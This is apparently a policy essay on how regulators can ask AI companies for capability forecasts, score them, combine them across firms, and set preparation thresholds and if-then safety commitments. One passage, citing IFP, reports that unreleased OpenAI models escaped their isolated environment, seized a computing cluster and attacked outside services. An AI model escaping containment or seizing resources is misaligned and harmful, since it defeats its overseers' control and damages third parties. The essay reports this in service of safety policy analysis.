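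The roadmap will contain dates for safety controls, not capability forecasts, so a company could meet every date and still be too late. If it plans to have stronger protection against theft by June 2027, outsiders can't judge whether that is soon enough unless they know when it expects to have a model that needs the protection. The companies could fix this by putting a capability forecast next to each control, but the accord's deadlines don't require one.

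Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models, and its estimates of how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing don't depend on any company's willingness to predict.

Testing gives governments firmer evidence than forecasts do, but with much less lead time. It can also make forecasts more useful, because independent tests are the best way to settle whether a company's estimate was right.

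### A question that officials could score

A question for companies needs a date, a test and a request for a probability. For cyberattacks, it might be:

> On your current plans, what is the probability that by 31 December 2027 your company will have trained a model that succeeds at least half the time on hacking challenges that take a median human expert 40 hours?

The terms would state that unreleased models count. An independent tester would choose the challenges, keep them secret and set the computing budget for each attempt. In January 2028 the company would have to provide its most capable model, in the version with the fewest safeguards, so that a refusal to help isn't mistaken for an inability to help. The tester would also need a rule for handling challenges found to be faulty.

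METR's example tier uses eight hours, but the best public models have already reached 27 hours on METR's tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks aren't all about hacking, so 40 hours is only a rough guess at a level that is still uncertain. Building enough challenges of that length would be expensive. Testers would have to pay experts to spend a week on each one or accept estimates of how long the challenges take.

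Officials should ask companies how likely they are to reach a milestone by each of several dates, such as the end of June 2027 and the end of 2028. A company that answers 5%, 20% and 60% for three dates has described most of its probability distribution, and nobody has to guess whether its "expected date" means a 10% or a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then.

The question includes the words "on your current plans" because a company can make the event less likely by deciding not to train the model. If it later changes its plans for safety reasons, it should record the change, and the question shouldn't count against its score. Otherwise a company that had forecast 90% would get a better forecasting score by training the model anyway.

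It would also be worth asking each company for the probability that *any* developer in the world will reach the same level by the same date. That estimate would cover Meta, DeepSeek and others that haven't signed the Code's safety chapter. A company might answer more freely about its competitors than about itself.

### Five companies at 20%

Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of crossing a tier next year, and all of them report it honestly. The median answer is 20%, which makes a crossing seem unlikely. If their chances are independent, however, the probability that at least one of them will cross is

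1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

or 67%. A government that is worried about the first dangerous model needs this figure. The median answers a different question, which is how likely a typical company is to cross.

Median dates mislead in the same way. If each company's chance stays at 20% a year, its own median date is about 3.1 years away, but the median date for the first of the five companies to reach the milestone is only about seven and a half months away. An official who read five reports that all gave a date about three years away could easily think there was plenty of time.

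The median is even less informative when one company is ahead. Suppose five companies answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 10%, but the chance that any of them crosses is at least 40%, because the leader alone has that chance. If the five outcomes are independent, it is about 60%.

In reality, the companies' chances are linked. They buy similar chips, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so a new method that helps one will probably help the others. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow them all down. The table shows how these shared causes change the result when each company's overall chance stays at 20%.

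| How the chances are linked | At least one company crosses | Three or more cross |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 67% | 6% |
| Equal odds of a good year (35% each) and a bad year (5% each) | 56% | 12% |
| A 25% chance of a breakthrough that gives each company an 80% chance; otherwise none can cross | 25% | 24% |
| All cross or none do | 20% | 20% |

Shared causes make it less likely that any company will cross, but more likely that several will cross at about the same time. If the companies' chances were independent, a government would usually have one dangerous model to deal with first. In the third row, if one company crosses, at least two others almost certainly will too, so an agreement with a single company would achieve little.

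One company's success can also make another's less likely. If chips were so scarce that exactly one of the five companies could cross, and each was equally likely to be that one, the chance of a crossing would be 100%. So if all five companies honestly answer 20%, the chance that at least one crosses could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. For AI it is probably somewhat below 67%, because many of the same causes affect all the companies, but nobody has enough data to calculate it.

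Competition may also make one crossing lead to others. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern whether to go further because a rival has already deployed something unsafe. According to CADE, the AI Office insisted at the July taskforce meeting that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Following a rival in this way would raise the chance of a second and third crossing without changing the chance of a first.

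To estimate the combined probability, officials need each company's answer and the reasoning behind it. The lower rows of the table are a better guide if all five companies base their 20% on the same new training method, while the top row is closer if they rely on different methods. The explanation of assumptions that the Code requires is therefore as useful as the estimate itself, and officials would see neither if they received only a pooled average.

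### Who should see the answers

Pooling the questionnaire's answers before they reach the AI Office would remove the information needed for these calculations. The Code already entitles the Office to see each company's named framework, including the timeline estimates. It would make more sense for the Office to receive named answers and publish only a summary.

An anonymous survey could still serve as a check. If companies consistently gave earlier dates anonymously than in their frameworks, that would suggest the signed estimates were too cautious. With so few companies, though, one unusual answer could produce the same gap.

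With so few companies, a published average can also reveal individual answers. Suppose five companies average 20% in the spring, a sixth joins in the autumn, and the new average is 26%. If the first five haven't changed their answers, the sixth must have said 56%, because 6 × 26 − 5 × 20 = 56. The AI Office could publish broad ranges instead, or wait until the answers are less sensitive, but either would make the results less useful to everyone else.

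Companies have good reasons to keep their forecasts secret. A forecast can reveal to rivals that a new method is working, and it can affect a company's share price. Thieves could also use it to learn when there will be a model worth stealing. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, arguing that the details could help other developers move faster. Under the Code, EU confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, but no legal rule can prevent every leak or break-in.

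Competition law limits how far companies can work on these forecasts together. EU law restricts competitors from exchanging commercially sensitive information about their future plans, and the date of a major advance could easily qualify. Samwald and colleagues allow joint forecasts, but remind companies that any cooperation must comply with EU law. A workshop where engineers from rival companies compared their training plans might produce better forecasts, but it would be legally risky. Each company could more safely send its answer separately to the AI Office or an independent body, which could return a summary without revealing any company's plans to its rivals.

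### Scores and penalties

Officials could give each company a Brier score once the date has passed, but they would need a very long time to learn much from the scores. Five companies answering questions on four risks twice a year would produce 40 forecasts annually. Because the answers share so many causes, those 40 might be worth only about two independent forecasts. Most questions about dangerous tiers would also take more than a year to resolve.

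Questions about ordinary test scores would give faster feedback. Before training a new model, a company could file a sealed forecast of its results on thirty tests. The company already has to give the AI Office the relevant evaluation results before putting the model on the European market, so officials could open the forecast and check it against them within months. They could also compare the forecast with a simple trend through the scores of earlier models. If the forecast didn't beat the trend, the company's inside information would be adding little, and officials would have less reason to trust its estimates for the dangerous tiers. A good record on ordinary tests wouldn't prove that a company was honest about dangerous abilities, where it has more to lose.

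Companies must include a changelog with every update to their framework, so the AI Office can also see whether estimated dates keep moving in the same direction. If a company's dates move earlier in all six of its updates, its estimates have probably been too late, either by mistake or on purpose.

A scoring rule encourages honesty only if the score matters more to the company than the other consequences of its answer. Under the Brier score, a company that believes *q* but reports *p* worsens its expected score by (*p* − *q*)². If it believes 40% and reports 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09, which is trivial if answering 40% would bring new restrictions on its most profitable model. Underreporting also distorts the combined forecast. If five independent companies each have a 20% chance of reaching a milestone but report 10%, the calculated chance that at least one reaches it falls from 67%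 to 41%.

The Code may give companies a reason to report later dates than they expect. Under Measure 4.2, a company must take precautions before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. Crossing a tier doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable, because the company may have adequate safeguards. But officials are more likely to ask whether those safeguards are ready if the company forecasts a crossing within four months than if it forecasts one in three years.

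Fines could push companies toward vaguer forecasts. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying misleading information. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not misleading, and the Code recognises that information about future developments may change. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to answer "between 2027 and 2035", a range that is hard to punish but too wide to help anyone prepare.

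Officials could ask for the probability that a milestone will be reached by a fixed date, which would rule out vague answers, and promise not to punish a company whose estimate proves wrong. The Code already offers a comparable assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Officials could then reserve penalties for companies that refuse to answer, give no reasons, or submit a forecast they don't believe. The last is hard to prove but not impossible. If a company gives the AI Office a probability of 10% but bases its security budget on 50%, the budget is written evidence, and EU law protects employees who report the discrepancy.

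## Preparing when the date is uncertain

An official can often decide whether to prepare for a milestone without knowing when it will arrive, because a rough probability may be enough. Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule to work out when a forecast is good enough to act on, and the rule also applies to AI.

### When a rough forecast is enough

The rule is to prepare when

probability × avoidable loss > cost of preparing

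Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and being unprepared costs 20. The threshold for preparing is then a probability of 1/20, or 5%. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 10% chance expects to lose 2 units by doing nothing, and one who gives it 60% expects to lose 12. Both expected losses are greater than the cost of preparing, so both forecasters should prepare despite their disagreement.

Only the loss that preparation would prevent counts. If preparation prevented only a quarter of the damage, the avoidable loss would be 5 and the threshold would be 20%, so the two forecasters would disagree about whether to prepare.

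They would also disagree about a very expensive measure. Suppose a permanent ban on new AI data centres would avoid the whole loss of 20 but cost 8. The threshold is now 40%, so the first forecaster should oppose the ban and the second should support it.

Because the ban would be hard to reverse, even the second forecaster might do better to wait. Suppose a test next year will show for certain whether the milestone is coming. Banning data centres now costs 8 whatever happens. Waiting costs 20 if the milestone comes before the test, 8 if the test shows it is coming and the government bans them then, and nothing in the 40% of cases where it never comes. If the chance of it coming before the test is 10%, waiting costs an average of 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, which is less than acting now. If the chance is 30%, the average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4, and the government should ban them now.

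Better forecasts are most valuable for expensive decisions like the ban. If the probability is 30%, a perfect forecast would save an average of 3.6 units on the ban, compared with 0.7 on the cheap measure.

The size of the loss can be as uncertain as the probability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a new model would add 1% to that damage and a $500 million programme could prevent the increase. The probability needed to justify the programme would be 10% on the central estimate, but between 5% and 50% across the interval. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any figure.

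The rule can justify almost any measure if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and no forecaster can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem in their review for RAND, and add that the harms of acting too early are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the research that a badly designed rule discouraged. One protection is to compare each measure with other uses of the same money, since preparing for pandemics or ordinary cyberattacks can also prevent very large losses.

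### When preparation takes two years

The cost-loss rule leaves out how long preparation takes, and governments are often slow. The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives the Defense Department until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The department then has until January 2028, just over two years after the act became law, to assess its major AI systems, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

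Another preparation takes two years, and a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by December 2028, 35% by December 2029, 43% by December 2030 and 50% by December 2031. The government needs to know how likely the milestone is to arrive before the preparation is finished. The median date doesn't show this, and because it is five years away, it can seem to leave plenty of time.

| Start | Finish | Chance that the milestone comes first |
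|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2028 | 25% |
| December 2027 | December 2029 | 35% |
| December 2028 | December 2030 | 43% |

Waiting a year raises the chance of being caught unprepared by 10 percentage points. With a loss of 20, that adds 2 to the expected loss, while delaying saves at most 1, the cost of preparing, so the government should start now. The calculation doesn't use the median date, so starting now would still be better than waiting a year if the median moved from 2031 to 2040 and the chances up to 2029 stayed the same.

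Even if work starts now, there is a 25% chance that the milestone will come before the measure is ready, and only a faster measure can reduce that chance. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. They suggest prioritizing those that governments can carry out quickly.

A government that waits for a warning before it prepares would need that warning two years ahead. It can manage with less notice by doing the slow parts first. If passing a law and hiring staff take 18 of the 24 months, it can do both now and leave the last six months of work until a warning comes. Help for people who lose their jobs to AI could work this way. Setting up benefits and retraining programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so a government could start on that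 now and wait for signs of job losses before it pays out more.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning means working out what to do in several possible futures without first agreeing on which is most likely. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is improbable, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for advanced AI the same way. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for.

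Planners can then check each policy against each scenario. Expertise in testing AI systems would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see whether workers need retraining makes sense mainly if it is distant.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, under human direction and review. The researchers used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5. They corrected invented citations and outdated facts, but noticed no errors that consistently pushed the analysis in one direction. The models come from three companies whose prospects the report discusses, so they may share a bias. However, the advice on scenarios is close to ordinary defence practice, and readers can judge it without trusting the models.

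The main objection to scenario planning is that it doesn't show how much to spend on each scenario. A finance ministry that can afford only two of five plans still needs probabilities to judge which futures are more likely. Rough probabilities are enough for cheap measures, but not for something like the data-centre ban.

Planners can also leave out an important scenario. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning only for comfortable futures, but they largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue. They mention a long period of stagnation but don't work out what governments should do during one.

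Still, waiting for experts to agree on a forecast can be futile. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The paper concludes that policymakers should prepare for both a government project and a private one. Under the cost-loss rule, a preparation that is worthwhile at any probability above 5% would be justified at either end of that interval.

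### Waiting for a capability instead of a date

An if-then commitment ties a safety measure to something that testers can observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that promises stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The company doesn't have to predict when its model will be able to do that. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the actions in such frameworks depend on if-then commitments.

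If-then commitments can also help people with very different forecasts agree. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. The think tank IFP suggests making this conditional. If automated research crossed a threshold that posed severe risks, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. Someone who doubts the threshold will ever be crossed gives up little by accepting the rule.

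The most serious objection is that a capability may appear between tests, or before the safeguard exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google's framework on this point and scores it 10% for how often it tests. Google runs extra tests when a model has "meaningful new capabilities", but a jump may already be too large for the planned safeguards by the time anyone notices it. The paper recommends testing often and on a fixed schedule.

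Google's alert thresholds are meant to provide a safety margin. The size of margin a company needs depends on how much a capability can grow before the safeguard is ready:

alert level = dangerous level / 2^((time between tests + time to build the safeguard) / doubling time)

In the worst case, a model passes the alert level the day after a test. The company discovers this at the next test and only then starts building the safeguard. The table shows what the alert level would have to be if an eight-hour time horizon were dangerous.

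| Time between tests | Time to build the safeguard | Alert level if horizons double every 7 months | Alert level if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 1 month | 6 months | 4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 6.6 hours | 5.4 hours |

Testing more often and building most of the safeguard in advance both help a lot, but neither fully solves the problem, because the formula assumes smooth growth. A careful company would halve the alert levels again to allow for a jump like Claude Opus 4.6's. It should also use the fastest plausible doubling time, since forecasters can take months to notice that a trend has steepened. With a wide margin, the company may pay for safeguards long before it needs them. The cost-loss rule can help it decide how wide the margin should be.

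Tests also have to begin before release, because models can do harm before then. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of their isolated environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

An if-then commitment is useless unless someone has written down the condition that triggers it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, the company's safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found that an earlier version had put off defining one and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. To its credit, Anthropic acted anyway, but outsiders could not have relied on the policy to make it do so.

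Competition can weaken even a well-written commitment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that companies racing each other are likely to undermine their own safeguards, and that a single government project could set one standard for when to stop. Such a project would end the race between American companies but not with other countries. Anterola and colleagues make the more modest proposal that all companies accept the same minimum thresholds and let outsiders check them.

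Sarma and colleagues are wary of thresholds that trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that designers expected to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their plans, such as an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If 80 hours counts as several weeks, METR's trend for tasks with checkable answers would reach that length in about May 2027.

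Their other example, AI automating more than half of AI research, would be much harder to judge. In Google's case, for example, officials could argue that the trigger had been met because of how much of the code AI writes, or that it hadn't because of how often people still have to guide it.

Some triggers could be met almost unnoticed, so someone needs to be responsible for checking them. Participants in the workshop thought a tenfold speed-up in AI research might not attract enough attention for the government to react in time.

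### Building resilience

Governments can also strengthen society's defences without tying them to any particular forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they favour resilience over trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay to argue that a new capability may not give attackers an advantage if practical obstacles remain.

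A hospital with well-tested backups can recover from a ransomware attack whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no recommendations, but it describes a similar approach to defending against biological attacks, in which controls on laboratory materials add a layer of protection outside the AI model. If one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm.

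Resilience also does well under the cost-loss rule because it is useful even if the milestone never arrives. Suppose the hospital's backups cost 1 unit but save 0.6 by protecting against ordinary attacks. The net cost of preparing for AI is then 0.4, and with an avoidable loss of 20, the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. IFP applies a similar test to its proposals, which should have low costs or clear benefits even if AI research is never fully automated.

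The main objection is that defences may come too late. IFP warns that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some areas, such as engineered viruses, where developing and distributing a countermeasure takes longer than using the new capability. Faster AI progress would leave defenders less time. Slow adoption across the economy gives workers and firms time to adjust, but one early user could still do great damage.

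Companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a company can do this only if it tests the model before release and recognises the danger.

### What official bodies are doing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves the choice to governments but gives examples of companies acting on incomplete evidence. In 2025, for instance, several took precautions against biological misuse.

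Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition of the experts' report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year because AI was improving too quickly for yearly editions to keep up.

The European Union asks companies when they expect to reach dangerous levels of capability. The US Congress has told the military to study the question. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's duties, which include analysing the forecast path of AI "across multiple time horizons" and preparing a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. It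 must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report will be public.

Senator Jim Banks wrote to the secretary in March to press for progress. In the letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he says nobody knows whether AI will advance rapidly or slowly and advises the department to prepare for both. He also suggests that the committee examine how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release.

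By 30 June, nothing public showed whether the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so Basumallik and colleagues don't find this alarming in itself. They are more concerned that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. At METR's current rate, time horizons would grow about sevenfold between the deadline for creating the committee and the deadline for its report.

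IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. California's AI safety law counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. If the center prevented one incident of that size every twelve years, it would roughly pay for itself.

The steering committee will have much less time to show that it is useful, because it expires on 31 December 2027, about three months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
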